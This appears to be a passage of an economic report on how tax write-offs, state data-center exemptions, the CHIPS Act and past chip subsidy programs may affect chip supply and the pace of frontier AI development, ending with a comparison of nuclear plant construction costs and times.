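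For a company that can borrow, demand matters far more than the tax break. Ignoring power and other running costs, the chips must earn $1 billion in today's money to break even with immediate write-off, and $1.033 billion without it. Expecting the chips to earn 3.3% more therefore makes up for losing the tax break. At the rate Todd calculated for 2025, the frontier companies' combined revenue rises by 3.3% in about eight days. The comparison is loose, since much of that growth came from running more chips rather than earning more on each one. But few companies could forecast demand for AI to within 3%.

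The timing of the tax changes also suggests that demand mattered more than tax breaks. From 2022 to early 2025, US tax law became less generous to both research and equipment, but frontier developers kept multiplying their compute. They might have grown faster under the old rules.

Zwick and Mahon's larger estimate gives a rough ceiling on how much immediate write-off could speed up frontier AI development. The tax saving they studied was similar, about $22 million on the same chips with a 35% tax rate and half the cost deducted immediately. If immediate write-off led frontier developers to buy 16.9% more chips, and compute doubles every six months, a given level of capability would arrive about six weeks sooner. If purchases rose only in proportion to the 3.3% saving, it would arrive about nine days sooner.

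### Why the largest companies may respond less

The companies that buy most AI chips are among the richest in the world and do not need a tax refund to pay for projects they want. ProPublica reported that Microsoft, which had earned $72.4 billion the year before, received more than 65% of the savings from a Washington State data center tax break since 2018.

Large buyers can also raise the price of what they buy, whereas a small manufacturer ordering another machine does not. When tax breaks lead the biggest cloud companies to order more AI chips while chip factories are full, those companies bid against each other and against foreign buyers. Some of the tax saving then goes to chip makers through higher prices, and some of the extra chips would otherwise have gone to other countries. Zwick and Mahon compared types of equipment and industries within one country, so their study could not detect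 either effect.

Some frontier developers resemble the firms that responded most. They may spend more than they earn, and Cowx and colleagues found that companies with negative operating cash flow cut research by 14%. But an immediate write-off brings no cash to a company without taxable profits. Such a company benefits only if a profitable cloud provider buys the chips and passes on part of the saving through lower rent. The 2022 research rule could affect an unprofitable developer more directly, by creating profits on paper that are then taxed. A developer that can raise money easily would pay the tax and carry on, while one with nervous investors might cut back. Tax policy probably affects frontier AI most when money is tight for other reasons.

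### State exemptions for data centers

American states compete for data centers mainly by exempting the centers' equipment from sales tax. Virginia, the largest data center market in the world, created its exemption in 2008 to attract an Apple data center, but Apple chose North Carolina. Virginia broadened the exemption in 2010, partly to compete with North Carolina, and it now costs the state $1.9 billion a year, according to Cardinal News' *A state study found that data center tax break was Virginia's 2nd-best* (2026).

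The most influential estimate of what a tax exemption for data centers achieves comes from the Virginia legislature's auditors, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC). In *Data Center and Manufacturing Incentives* (2019), JLARC estimated that up to 90% of the economic activity of the data centers that used Virginia's exemption would not have occurred in the state without it. JLARC based this figure on the size of the incentive, not on observations of where data centers went. It calculated that the exemption was worth about 21% of the data centers' operating costs over 20 years, then used a scale based on work by the economist Timothy Bartik to convert that value into a share of activity induced. JLARC acknowledged that the method ignores other reasons for choosing a site, such as Northern Virginia's dense fiber-optic network. Its estimates of the jobs and income that the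 exemption created all assume the 90%.

Georgia's evaluators used the same 90% in 2022, when they had almost no data of their own. *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (Justice and Shepherd 2025) replaced it with 30%, using a statistical model that was built on a national database of data centers and allowed for competing exemptions in neighboring states. It estimates that 70% of Georgia's data center construction would have happened anyway, so the state forgoes tax on more than three data centers for each one it gains. It adds that exemptions may become less effective as more states offer them. The new figure has better evidence behind it, but it may depend on projects that never get built. Georgia has 63 active data centers, 35 under construction and 249 only announced.

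Both percentages estimate how much of its industry a state would lose by ending its exemption while other states kept theirs. Suppose two neighboring states each have 1,000 megawatts of data centers, and each would lose 300 to the other if it alone ended its exemption. Auditors in each state could correctly report that its exemption accounts for 30% of its industry. If both states ended their exemptions at the same time, neither would have an advantage, and the total would stay near 2,000 megawatts, minus whatever the higher cost deterred. Adding the two states' figures would suggest that the exemptions had created 600 megawatts.

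Actual state tax rules are close to this example. *Sound Policies Not Subsidies Data Center Equipment Tax Exemptions*, from the National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, counts 38 states that exempt new data center equipment or have no general sales tax. Industry representatives told JLARC that exemptions play a role in where they build, according to News-Press NOW. *Comprehensive JLARC Study on Data Centers Highlights Positive Impacts to Virginia Economy*, from the Virginia Association of Counties, reports that in 2024 JLARC listed letting Virginia's exemption expire in 2035 as a way to slow the industry's growth in the state. Most of that growth would probably move to other states, since so many would still offer a similar deal.

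Ending the exemptions everywhere at once would amount to a national tax on compute. A 6% sales tax on $1 billion of chips is $60 million, or about $47 million after the company deducts it from its taxable profits. That $47 million is nearly twice what the company saves by writing off the chips immediately. If each 1% rise in cost reduces chip purchases by 1% to 2%, and compute doubles every six months, the tax would delay frontier developers by two weeks to a month. They could avoid part of the tax by installing the chips in another country.

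## Evaluations of the CHIPS Act

Unlike tax write-offs for buying chips, the CHIPS and Science Act, which President Biden signed in August 2022, makes chips cheaper to produce in the United States. Its supporters mainly wanted the country to depend less on East Asian factories. The law could also affect frontier AI, because a new factory outside Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, might increase the total supply.

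### Grants and a tax credit

The CHIPS Act provides $52.7 billion in total, including $39 billion in grants for chip factories (fabs). Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen (2025), in *Employment Impacts of the CHIPS Act*, report that by May 2025 the Commerce Department had awarded up to $33.7 billion in direct funding and $5.5 billion in loans. Intel won the largest grant, $7.9 billion. TSMC won $6.6 billion, plus $5 billion in loans, for three fabs in Arizona.

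Companies receive the money only as they reach construction milestones, so payments lag far behind awards. The Commerce Department completed its first major awards in November 2024, more than two years after the law passed. Intel received the first payment for its Ohio site, $1.5 billion, in May 2026, after finishing the basement of the first fab there, according to *CHIPS Act Funding Hits $1.5B Intel Ohio Milestone* (Mills, 2026), an article on a small news site.

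The law also gave companies a tax credit worth 25% of what they invest in plants that make chips or chipmaking equipment. In July 2025, Congress raised the rate to 35%, effective at the end of that year. Bloomberg Tax's *Semiconductor Tax Credit Boost Only Helps Projects in Progress* explains that a company can take the credit as cash even if it owes no tax. The credit therefore helps loss-making companies in a way that faster write-offs do not. A leading-edge fab can cost $28 billion, according to *U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Tax Credits Need To Be Extended and Broadened* from ITIF, a think tank that supports the credit. If all of that qualified, the credit would be worth $7 billion at the old rate and $9.8 billion at the new one, both more than TSMC's grant for three fabs.

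Companies must begin construction by December 31, 2026 to qualify for the tax credit. On November 19, a Republican and a Democratic senator introduced a bill to extend that deadline by five years, according to the Korean news report *관세로 압박하고 세액공제 연장 추진…美 반도체 투자 유치 총력* (박, 2026). The credit's rate rose but its deadline stayed the same, so much of the extra money goes to companies that had already decided to build.

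### The effect on jobs

The most careful evaluation of the law measures employment, because job figures appear years before figures on chip output. Erten and colleagues used difference-in-differences on county employment records from 2015 to early 2025 to compare 149 counties that already had a chip facility with 752 that had other high-technology employers but no chip production. They also compared the 83 chip counties that had a fab with the 66 that had only other kinds of chip facility. In their preferred version, they weighted the comparison counties so that employment trends before mid-2021 matched.

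| Comparison | Extra chip jobs per affected county | Extra chip jobs nationally | Extra jobs in related industries nationally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counties against other high-technology counties | 110 | 16,390 | 30,694 |
| Fab counties against other chip counties | 180 | 14,940 | 15,106 |

The national figures are the estimates per county multiplied by the number of affected counties. The direct gain of roughly 15,000 to 16,000 jobs is about a 12% rise in chip employment in those counties. Most of the related jobs are in construction and may end when the building work does. Some of the other estimates behind the last column are too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The study found no clear gain in the affected counties' total employment or economic output.

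Chip employment began to rise around June 2021, when the Senate passed an earlier version of the bill, and had nearly stopped rising by the time Biden signed the final version in August 2022. Erten and colleagues conclude that companies hired in anticipation of the law. Chipmakers' share prices rose sharply relative to the market the day after the earlier bill was filed in May 2021. That November, the chief executive of SkyWater, a Minnesota chipmaker, told investors he was confident it would become law.

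The share prices are weaker evidence than they look, because investors would also bid up a company's shares if they expected the government to pay for a fab the company was going to build anyway.

### The dispute over the comparison

Chodorow-Reich (2025), in *Comments and Discussion*, points out that the comparison counties started with almost no chip jobs and never had more than 3,000 in total in either version. If a chip county goes from 1,000 chip jobs to 1,110 while its comparison county stays at zero, the method gives an estimate of 110, which is all of the chip county's growth. The estimate therefore counts almost all job growth from a nationwide or worldwide rise in demand for chips as an effect of the law.

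The county data also omit about 25% of chip employment in May 2021, because government statisticians withhold figures that would reveal a single employer's workforce. Several of the companies that later won awards were in counties with withheld figures. Erten and colleagues counted the missing figures as zero, and their estimates rise when they drop those counties instead.

To test whether the growth was unusual, Chodorow-Reich compared national chip employment with a weighted mix of other high-technology industries. Chip employment grew faster from May 2021 through 2022, but it then stayed flat for more than a year after the law passed. Most of the construction funded by the grants was planned for 2026 or later. The early growth could have come from a global chip shortage rather than from the law. The shortage also helped persuade Congress to act.

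German employment supports that explanation. After Chodorow-Reich removed jumps caused by changes in how German statisticians classify companies, the data showed that employment was flat in 2019 and 2020, rose from spring 2021 through 2022 and fell in 2024, much as in the United States. Without that correction, the German trend before 2021 looks quite different, and neither side could establish for certain which version is right.

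In their reply, Erten and colleagues argued that the shortage came too early to explain the hiring, since waiting times for chips jumped around January 2021, five months before employment did. Chip employment in Canada also did not rise comparably, although the Canadian industry is a tenth the size of the American one. They also compared chip counties whose companies later won awards with those whose companies did not. Chip jobs still grew more in the counties with awards, but the gap was smaller than in the main results. This comparison deals with the problem of empty counties, but companies that won awards were probably planning to expand more than the others anyway.

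Goldberg (2025), a Yale economist who also commented on the study, was more favorable. Because the chip industry exists in only a few counties, Goldberg accepted that the estimates reflect a national effect. Companies may have hired early because they took the law as a commitment to the industry, or because they wanted to look capable of delivering when they bid for grants. But Goldberg doubted that the effect would last. National chip employment had fallen from above 200,000 to about 190,000 by early 2025, compared with roughly 185,000 before the bill, according to NBER's summary of the study, *Job Growth in Counties Targeted by the CHIPS and Science Act* (2026). Goldberg also thought the law could hardly have increased the number of engineers in chip plants so quickly without drawing them from other high-technology work.

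The jobs study therefore gives a plausible upper estimate of the law's early effect on hiring, since the chip shortage probably caused part of the measured effect. It gives little information about chip supply because modern fabs need enormous amounts of equipment and relatively few workers. TSMC expected its first two Arizona fabs, a $40 billion investment, to employ about 10,000 people in high-technology jobs, or $4 million per job. The questions that matter to Goldberg are whether the new plants produce chips, of which generation, and at what cost.

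### Factories

Inflation-adjusted US spending on factory construction rose from $70 billion a year in the second quarter of 2021 to almost $150 billion by mid-2024, then leveled off. This includes battery and clean energy plants, which were subsidized by a separate law signed a week after the CHIPS Act. Company filings collected by Erten and colleagues show that investment by 23 US-listed chip companies rose in 2021 and 2022 but was fairly flat in the two years after the CHIPS Act passed. The data leave out TSMC and Samsung, two of the largest builders, so they probably understate the later growth.

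박 counts more than 160 chip projects announced in 30 states since the law passed, with over $825 billion of planned private investment. Many of those projects are years from completion, and companies can easily scale back their plans.

Several of the best-known projects were also announced before the law passed. TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020, Intel announced two more fabs in Arizona in March 2021, and GlobalFoundries announced an expansion in New York that July. Samsung chose Taylor, Texas, in November 2021, and Intel chose Ohio in January 2022. The companies may have made these plans because they expected subsidies, so the dates alone don't prove that they would have built without them. Intel postponed its Ohio groundbreaking ceremony in June 2022 while the bill was stuck in Congress, though this may have been partly to pressure lawmakers. Micron announced its New York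 memory chip complex in October 2022, two months after the law passed.

The subsidy cannot guarantee a fast result. Intel first planned to start production in Ohio in 2025, but that year it said production would start in 2030 or 2031. A shortage of skilled workers may also become a limit. Hsiao (2026), in *US chip factory buildout faces possible delays*, reports a forecast that the American chip industry will be short nearly 157,000 people by 2030.

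### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC makes most of the world's leading AI processors, so its Arizona site is the most important test of the law for AI. The first fab there took about three and a half years from the start of construction in 2021 to volume production in late 2024. Fab 18 in Tainan, Taiwan, where TSMC first mass-produced chips of a similar generation, took a little over two years, from groundbreaking in January 2018 to volume production in 2020. TSMC's first fab in Kumamoto, Japan, which makes older kinds of chips, took about two years and eight months. TSMC had experienced builders and suppliers nearby in Tainan, but it had not built a fab in the United States since the 1990s.

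The second Arizona fab will make 3-nanometer chips, which use manufacturing technology one generation newer than the first fab's 4-nanometer chips. In December 2022 TSMC said construction had started and it expected production in 2026. It later moved the date to 2028, then in January 2026 brought it forward to the second half of 2027. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said American customers had urged the company to go faster, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026). TSMC has made 3-nanometer chips in Taiwan since the end of 2022, so Arizona will be nearly five years behind.

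*TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that equipment should start arriving at TSMC's third Arizona fab in September 2027. TSMC broke ground on the fifth fab on December 4, 2026, and has given no public date for production there (GeekRadar, *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab*, 2026). The Arizona Commerce Authority says Arizona will have about 30% of TSMC's capacity for 2-nanometer and newer chips once all the announced fabs are complete. Construction will continue past 2030.

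TSMC has promised to invest $265 billion in the United States, but the CHIPS Act is only one possible reason. The Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) credits the latest $100 billion to a trade deal with Taiwan. The government also plans a tariff on chips that would exempt companies committed to manufacturing in the United States, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*. Demand for AI chips has soared too. *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona* (James, 2026) reports that TSMC may spend up to $64 billion worldwide in 2026. Its entire CHIPS Act grant is about a tenth of that, so a lack of cash probably did not keep it from building fabs.

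### More chips or the same chips elsewhere

According to ITIF, building a fab and operating it for ten years costs at least 30% more in the United States than in Taiwan, South Korea or Singapore. Grants and credits that close this gap encourage companies to build in Arizona instead of Taiwan. They do much less to encourage companies to build more fabs in total, because a subsidized American fab costs a company about as much as an unsubsidized one in Taiwan.

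Consistent with this reasoning, Chodorow-Reich suggests that the shortage made companies expand somewhere and the promise of subsidies brought the expansion to the United States. The industry's case for extending the credit rests partly on the same idea, since American chipmakers warn that without it investment will go to other countries.

Some of the capacity could still be additional. TSMC is expanding in Taiwan and abroad, and TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Eyes 2H27 3nm Mass Production at Arizona Fab 2* (2026) cites reports that the company is shortening construction schedules everywhere. If land, electricity or engineers limit how fast TSMC can build in Taiwan, an American fab may add to the total. The subsidies could also have kept financially weaker companies such as Intel building when they would otherwise have stopped. But every advanced fab needs lithography machines that only the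 Dutch firm ASML makes, so when those machines are scarce, installing one in Arizona leaves one fewer for Taiwan.

A new fab also adds AI compute only if the other steps in production keep up. Companies must package an AI processor with its memory before anyone can use it, and packaging has been a bottleneck. TSMC is expanding its packaging capacity mainly in Taiwan, where *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* (Qin and Yang, 2026) describes a small city turning into one of the world's largest packaging centers. In April 2026, the company had only begun early work on its first Arizona packaging plant, according to Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026). Some of the chips made in Arizona also go into phones and computers. The site now supplies Apple with 100 million chips a year, according to AppleInsider's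 *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026).

An optimistic forecast cited by ITIF is that the United States will make 28% of the world's advanced logic chips, the kind that includes AI processors, by 2032, up from almost none in 2022. This gives a rough ceiling on how much the law could speed up AI, assuming that none of this capacity would have existed anywhere without the law and that AI gets its usual share of it. By the rule of thumb for lost compute, losing this capacity would delay AI by about three months if compute doubles every six months, or by almost six months if it doubles every year. If four-fifths of the capacity would have been built in Asia anyway, the delay shrinks to between two weeks and a month.

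Even the upper limit applies only to the early 2030s. By the end of 2027, TSMC should have two Arizona fabs in production, and it had planned the first before the law passed. If the AI Futures Project's forecasts for 2027 are right, most of the factories the law subsidizes will open too late to affect when AI can do the work of top researchers.

Michel (2026), in *CHIPS Act Tax Credit*, calls the expiring credit a subsidy for data centers and argues that Congress should let it lapse. Congress's decision will have little effect on AI development in the next few years, because a fab that misses the December deadline would not produce chips before about 2030 anyway.

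## The long record of state support for chip industries

The US government was the chip industry's first big customer. In 1965 the military bought 72% of integrated circuits, according to *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026). These orders gave companies time to learn mass production, and the military required its contractors to share technology. Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and China later spent public money to catch up. The CHIPS Act is a recent example of many such programs.

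The usual economic argument for state support of chip industries is learning by doing, meaning that a producer's unit cost falls as its accumulated output grows. If the effect is strong, a government could pay for a company's expensive early years and then stop.

### Learning by doing

A factory makes many identical chips on each silicon wafer, and a tiny flaw can ruin a chip. The share that works is called the yield. Irwin and Klenow (1994) report in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* that as much as 90% of output can be faulty early in a chip's life, and that experience can bring this below 10%. Hatch and Mowery (1998) found in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* that yields improve because engineers work at it, not automatically with volume. They also found that companies lose some of what their engineers have learned when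 they move a new process out of the plant that developed it.

Economists describe the effect with a simple curve:

unit cost = starting cost × (accumulated output)^(−b)

The learning rate is the percentage by which cost falls each time accumulated output doubles, or 1 − 2^(−b). With a learning rate of 20%, b is about 0.32, and a chip that costs $100 to make once a company has produced a million of them would cost $80 once it has produced two million.

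| Chips made so far | Cost of the next chip |
|---|---|
| 1 million | $100 |
| 2 million | $80 |
| 4 million | $64 |
| 8 million | $51 |
| 16 million | $41 |

An established foreign company has made 8 million chips and sells them at its cost of $51 each. A newcomer that has made 1 million would lose $49 on its next chip. If a government covers the newcomer's losses for the few years it takes to reach 8 million too, it spends about $98 million, and the newcomer can then match the foreign price without help.

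The example assumes that the foreign company does not improve, that the chip stays on sale long enough, and that nobody else would have lent the newcomer the money. Private investors will often fund early losses if they expect later profits to cover them.

Irwin and Klenow measured how strong the effect is in DRAM, the main memory chips in computers. They used quarterly shipments from 32 companies for seven generations of chip between 1974 and 1992. With no cost figures, they inferred costs from prices and market shares, using a standard model of competition between a few large producers. The learning rate averaged 20%, compared with the 28% the industry usually assumed. When they allowed for a steady trend in costs unrelated to output, the average was still 18%, but for one generation the effect almost disappeared.

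A second result weakens the case for temporary subsidies. Experience with one generation of memory chips clearly helped with the next in only two of seven cases. When the industry moved from 16-kilobit to 64-kilobit chips, seven companies with no DRAM experience successfully entered the market, while five others left. A generation lasted three to five years, so Irwin and Klenow concluded that any gains from promoting the industry might be short-lived. In the example above, the newcomer's experience from making 8 million chips would help it little once customers wanted the next generation.

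### When foreign rivals learn too

Companies also learn from each other, through shared suppliers, joint ventures and engineers who change jobs. Irwin and Klenow estimated that a company learned about three times as much from making one more chip itself as from a competitor making one. The competitor's nationality made no difference. A company's competitors together usually made more than three times as many chips as it did, so it learned more in total from their production than from its own.

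Suppose that two companies in different countries have each made 10 million chips, and that each chip one company makes adds as much to the other's experience as making 0.3 of a chip itself. Each company has the equivalent of 13 million chips of experience. One government pays its company to make another 10 million. That company's experience rises to 23 million and its costs fall by 17%. The foreign company's experience rises to 16 million and its costs fall by 6.5%, although its government has spent nothing. The subsidized company ends up with an 11% cost advantage, instead of the 20% it would have had if learning had stayed inside each company.

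This is disappointing for a government that wants its own industry to win, but it also means a subsidy can speed up chipmaking worldwide, as long as the subsidized chips add to world output. The possible gain for AI is small. With a learning rate of 20%, raising the world's accumulated output of a chip by a tenth cuts its manufacturing cost by about 3%. If compute were doubling every six months, all of that saving reached AI companies, and they bought 1% to 2% more chips for each 1% fall in price, frontier AI would arrive one to two weeks sooner. Manufacturing is only part of a chip's price, so the real gain would be smaller.

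### What subsidies do to world output

The memory chips of the 1980s were very different from AI processors, which companies such as Nvidia design and contract manufacturers such as TSMC make. Goldberg and colleagues studied contract manufacturing using 17,089 quarterly reports from chip designers on what they paid for wafers between 2004 and 2019. Their model leaves out memory chips and treats each country as one company, because the reports show the country of the factory but not its owner.

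The estimated learning rate was 4.5% when the model counted only producers' own output of one generation, 12.4% when it also counted their experience with other generations, and 22.3% when it added foreign producers' experience. A producer learned about seven times as much from one more unit of its own output as from one more unit made abroad. But foreign output was often more than seven times as large, so foreign experience probably mattered more in total. Unlike Irwin and Klenow, the study found that experience carries over between generations, which makes it more plausible that temporary support could have lasting effects in processors than in memory.

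The evidence that chipmakers learn from factories in other countries comes largely from newcomers' prices. When Chinese factories began making 90-nanometer chips, they charged less than the Taiwanese and Japanese factories that had started earlier, as if they had already learned from those factories. Government support for the first years of production would also lead to low starting prices. Goldberg and colleagues could not rule out that explanation, though they found that newcomers in other countries also started with low prices.

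The estimated learning rate with all spillovers was about 8% early in the project. By October 2025 it was 44%, with a plausible range of 21% to 60%, according to *International Spillovers of Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, a set of slides (Goldberg 2025). The sign of the effect has stayed the same throughout, but its size is still uncertain.

As of their February 2026 paper, Goldberg and colleagues were still running simulations to calculate how subsidies affect world output. In theory, subsidies could raise output by lowering costs for everyone through learning, or reduce it by moving production to less efficient factories and strengthening companies that then raise prices. Producers also take learning into account without any subsidy. Taiwan's prices would typically have been 9% higher if its manufacturers had ignored the future savings from making more chips now.

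*Technology Rivalry and Resilience Under Trade Disruptions* (Miao, 2024) models how advanced chip companies decide how much to spend on research and where to build. Miao estimates that a company behind the leader pays only 22% of what the leader paid for each unit of research. In the simulations, a 25% US investment subsidy raises the welfare of chip buyers in other countries by 4.6% if they face a 20% risk that trade in chips breaks down, and 70% of that gain comes from faster innovation. With a 35% risk, US welfare rises by 6%, but only 15% of that gain comes from faster innovation. The rest comes from lower prices and having factories at home if trade stops.

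These results come from a model of one country acting alone. *Industrial Policy and Trade Tensions in Strategic Sectors*, an International Monetary Fund working paper by Rotunno, Ruta and Verma (2026), found that recent subsidies and import tariffs in strategic sectors have lowered welfare worldwide. Both findings could be right, since tariffs raise prices for buyers and several governments may pay for the same factories.

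Learning may also fail to make a subsidized factory competitive. In *Industrial Policy, Location Choice, and Firm Performance in High-Tech Manufacturing*, Zhuo and Tiew modeled the effect of building Fab 14, one of TSMC's large Taiwanese factories, in the United States instead. Building there would have cost $1.2 billion more, which grants and credits at CHIPS Act rates could roughly cover. But the factory would also have earned $1.6 to $1.8 billion less, mostly in later years, when more competitors could make the same chips and customers for older chips had shifted to Asia. In the model, tariffs on imported chips reversed this result by keeping cheaper foreign chips out. The simulation covers one factory in the market of 2004 to 2015, so it is only a rough guide to TSMC's factories in Arizona.

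### Sematech

In 1987, 14 American chip companies set up Sematech, a research consortium meant to improve their manufacturing. Japanese companies had overtaken them in world chip sales the year before. The Department of Defense paid up to $100 million a year, about half the budget. Sematech tested new equipment, worked on etching finer circuits and passed the results to its members, but did not sell chips itself.

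Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, considered two ways the Sematech consortium might affect its members' research. It might commit them to research that companies otherwise neglect because the benefits leak to competitors, in which case members would spend more in total. Or it might let them share work that each had been doing separately, in which case they would spend less. Only the first would justify a subsidy, because companies that save money by sharing work have enough reason to do so without one.

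One study compared 71 US chip companies from 1970 to 1993, six of them members of the research consortium Sematech. After the consortium began, members' research spending fell by between 1 and 1.8 percentage points of sales relative to the other companies. The drop was about $300 million a year, or 9% of the industry's research spending. Members' profits as a share of sales also rose, which fits the idea that they saved money by sharing research.

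Lower spending does not necessarily mean slower progress, because 14 companies that stop duplicating each other's experiments may learn just as much for less money. Irwin and Klenow also looked for an effect on productivity, but the data were too erratic to show one. Companies chose whether to join, and non-members may have changed their own spending in response to Sematech, which would distort a comparison between the two groups. The study gives no sign that federal money led members to do more research.

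American companies regained the largest share of the world chip market in 1993, about five years after the first federal payments. The industry's profits had begun to recover in 1988, too early for Sematech's research to have had much effect, although some people credit it with the recovery. The dollar had fallen sharply, which made American chips cheaper abroad, and the market was shifting from memory chips towards microprocessors, an American strength. In 1986 the United States had also pressed Japan into an agreement under which Japanese companies cut their output. Irwin and Klenow's earlier study found that the agreement affected two generations of memory chip about as much as a 25% rise in Japanese producers' costs. It is one of the few measured cases in which one government slowed another country's chip production, and it worked because Japan depended on the American market.

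### Four attempts to catch up

No comparable study exists for the Asian chip programs, so the evidence is mostly historical. The table shows how long each country took to make chips as advanced as any in the world.

| Country | Start of state support | Reached the frontier | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1950s (licensing of foreign technology); 1976 (joint research) | About 1980, in memory chips | 25 years or more; 4 years from the start of joint research |
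| South Korea | 1977 | 1992, in memory chips | 15 years |
| Taiwan | Mid-1970s | About 2018, in processors | Just over 40 years |
| China | 1960s; 2014 (national fund) | Not yet | More than 60 years; 12 years so far from the start of the fund |

Each program looks faster when measured from its last and largest payment. All four countries were also copying a leader, which Miao's estimate suggests is cheaper than leading. Their records are therefore weak evidence of how much a country already at the frontier could speed up its own progress.

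Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry decided which companies could license foreign technology, and in 40% of cases it forced changes to the contract in the companies' favor. From 1976 to 1980 it brought five competitors together in the VLSI project to research denser chips. The state telephone company also passed its designs for two generations of memory chip to other Japanese companies. The VLSI project impressed American policymakers and influenced the 1984 US law that made Sematech possible, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *SEMATECH semiconductor manufacturing equipment development*.

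It is less clear that the project caused Japan's success. Japanese companies had two decades of experience with American technology by then, and their home market was hard for foreign companies to enter. Irwin and Klenow found that Japanese companies learned from production no faster than their competitors. If joint research mattered a great deal, Japanese companies should have learned more from each other than companies elsewhere did, but the data were too imprecise to show whether they had.

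South Korea's government named semiconductors a strategic product in its plan for 1977 to 1981, when the country's income per person was about the same as Guatemala's. It protected the home market, built an industrial estate and set up a public research institute, ETRI, that worked with the large conglomerates. Public money paid for most of South Korea's chip research through the 1980s. By 1988 Samsung was one of the six largest makers of one-megabit memory chips.

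Other causes also contributed. Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai made 22 technology deals with foreign firms, mostly American, between 1983 and 1985 alone, and they had the money to keep investing through years of losses. The 1986 agreement that restrained Japanese output probably helped them too, because it came just as they were entering the market.

The strongest causal evidence on Korean policy comes from a program broader than chips. The economist Nathan Lane studied South Korea's drive to build heavy and chemical industries, which began in 1973 and ended after President Park Chung-hee's assassination in 1979. He compared the favored industries, including steel, shipbuilding and electronics, with the rest of manufacturing before, during and after the drive. The favored industries grew faster and kept their gains after the support ended, and industries that bought from them also benefited.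 This is good evidence that temporary support can have lasting effects. It does not show how much the whole economy gained, because the favored industries may have drawn workers and capital from others, and it does not isolate the effect on chips.

**Taiwan.** The state did most here, because the country had few large companies to work with. In the mid-1970s it founded a public laboratory that ran its own pilot factory with technology from the American company RCA. The laboratory did the risky early research, then passed the results to private industry through licenses and new companies, including TSMC in 1987. The government recruited Morris Chang, who had run the chip business at Texas Instruments, to lead TSMC. Goldberg's slides also credit an educated population, low wages and weak environmental rules.

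Subsidies alone do not explain why TSMC made chips only for other companies, which meant that designers no longer needed their own factories. Nvidia and most of today's AI processors developed under this arrangement. Taiwan's laboratory may therefore have sped up AI more than any other program described here, but the effect came about four decades after the first funding, and nobody had planned it.

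**China.** The state has backed chipmaking since the 1960s and has sought foreign partners since the 1980s. Goldberg and colleagues describe the government's repeated failures to find partners for the companies it chose. One explanation is that until the 2010s Chinese buyers wanted too few chips for the government to trade access to its market for technology, as it had with cars. In 2014 the government set up a national investment fund, known as the Big Fund. By Zhuo and Tiew's count, the fund has put around $50 billion into the industry, mostly into factories. A third round followed in 2024, partly in response to foreign export controls.

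China now makes many older kinds of chip, but Goldberg and colleagues put its share of world chip fabrication at 7%, none of it at the frontier. Too little state support does not seem to explain this small share, since China's support between 2010 and 2022 came to $42 for every $1,000 of its average annual output, compared with $51 in South Korea. Goldberg and colleagues found no country outside the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology, and American allies could get that technology on much easier terms than China could.

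### Programs that failed

Every successful latecomer that Goldberg and colleagues know of used aggressive state support early on, but such support may still fail more often than it succeeds. If twelve governments subsidized a chip industry and three succeeded, a historian who studied only those three would find subsidies in every case, although nine of the twelve had failed. Goldberg also warns in slides that the best international data on support for individual chip companies, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, are skewed towards large and successful companies.

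Companies often drop out of the memory chip business. Of the 32 companies in Irwin and Klenow's data, only Fujitsu, Hitachi, NEC and Texas Instruments made all seven generations of chips. Inmos, which the British government founded in 1978 and backed with about £50 million, made only two before dropping out. The government sold its stake in 1984.

Chinese local governments have lost money on a larger scale. Hongxin, a company founded in Wuhan in 2017, promised to invest about 128 billion yuan (nearly $20 billion) in advanced factories. After it ran out of money, the local government took it over in 2020. The company dismissed its staff the next year without having brought a chip to market.

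Success can also be temporary. In 2009, Japan's government put public money into Elpida, the country's last large maker of DRAM. The company went bankrupt in 2012, and its American competitor Micron bought it.

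## Comparisons of permitting, power supply and building speed

A government can also change how fast an industry builds by changing how builders get approval. The time saved depends on whether builders are waiting for officials or for equipment, workers and customers. Nuclear power has the longest record for separating these causes of delay, because many countries have built similar reactors under different rules.

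### Nuclear power in four countries

Researchers usually compare "overnight" costs, which leave out the interest that a builder pays during construction.

| Country | Overnight cost | Construction time |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Rose about tenfold from the 1960s to the 2000s | 40 to 60 months for plants finished in the 1960s; often 150 to 200 by the late 1970s |
| France | At least doubled over the same period | 65 to 90 months for its main early series |
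| South Korea | Fell continuously | Shorter than the world median since 1990 |
| China | Halved by the early 2000s, then stayed about level | 60 to 72 months |

The cost trends for the United States, France and China come from *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025), and the American and French building times come from Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*. South Korea's cost trend comes from the Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, a summary of a 2016 paper on 349 reactors in seven countries. The institute is a think tank that favors nuclear power.

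The cost figures are open to dispute. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, called overnight costs, which exclude interest, incomplete and misleading. Interest can add billions of dollars to a plant that takes 15 years to build, so overnight costs make slow builders look cheaper than they are. South Korea's utility also supplies its own cost data without an independent audit, according to the Institute for Progress' *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023). Building times are more reliable, because outsiders can see when a reactor starts up.

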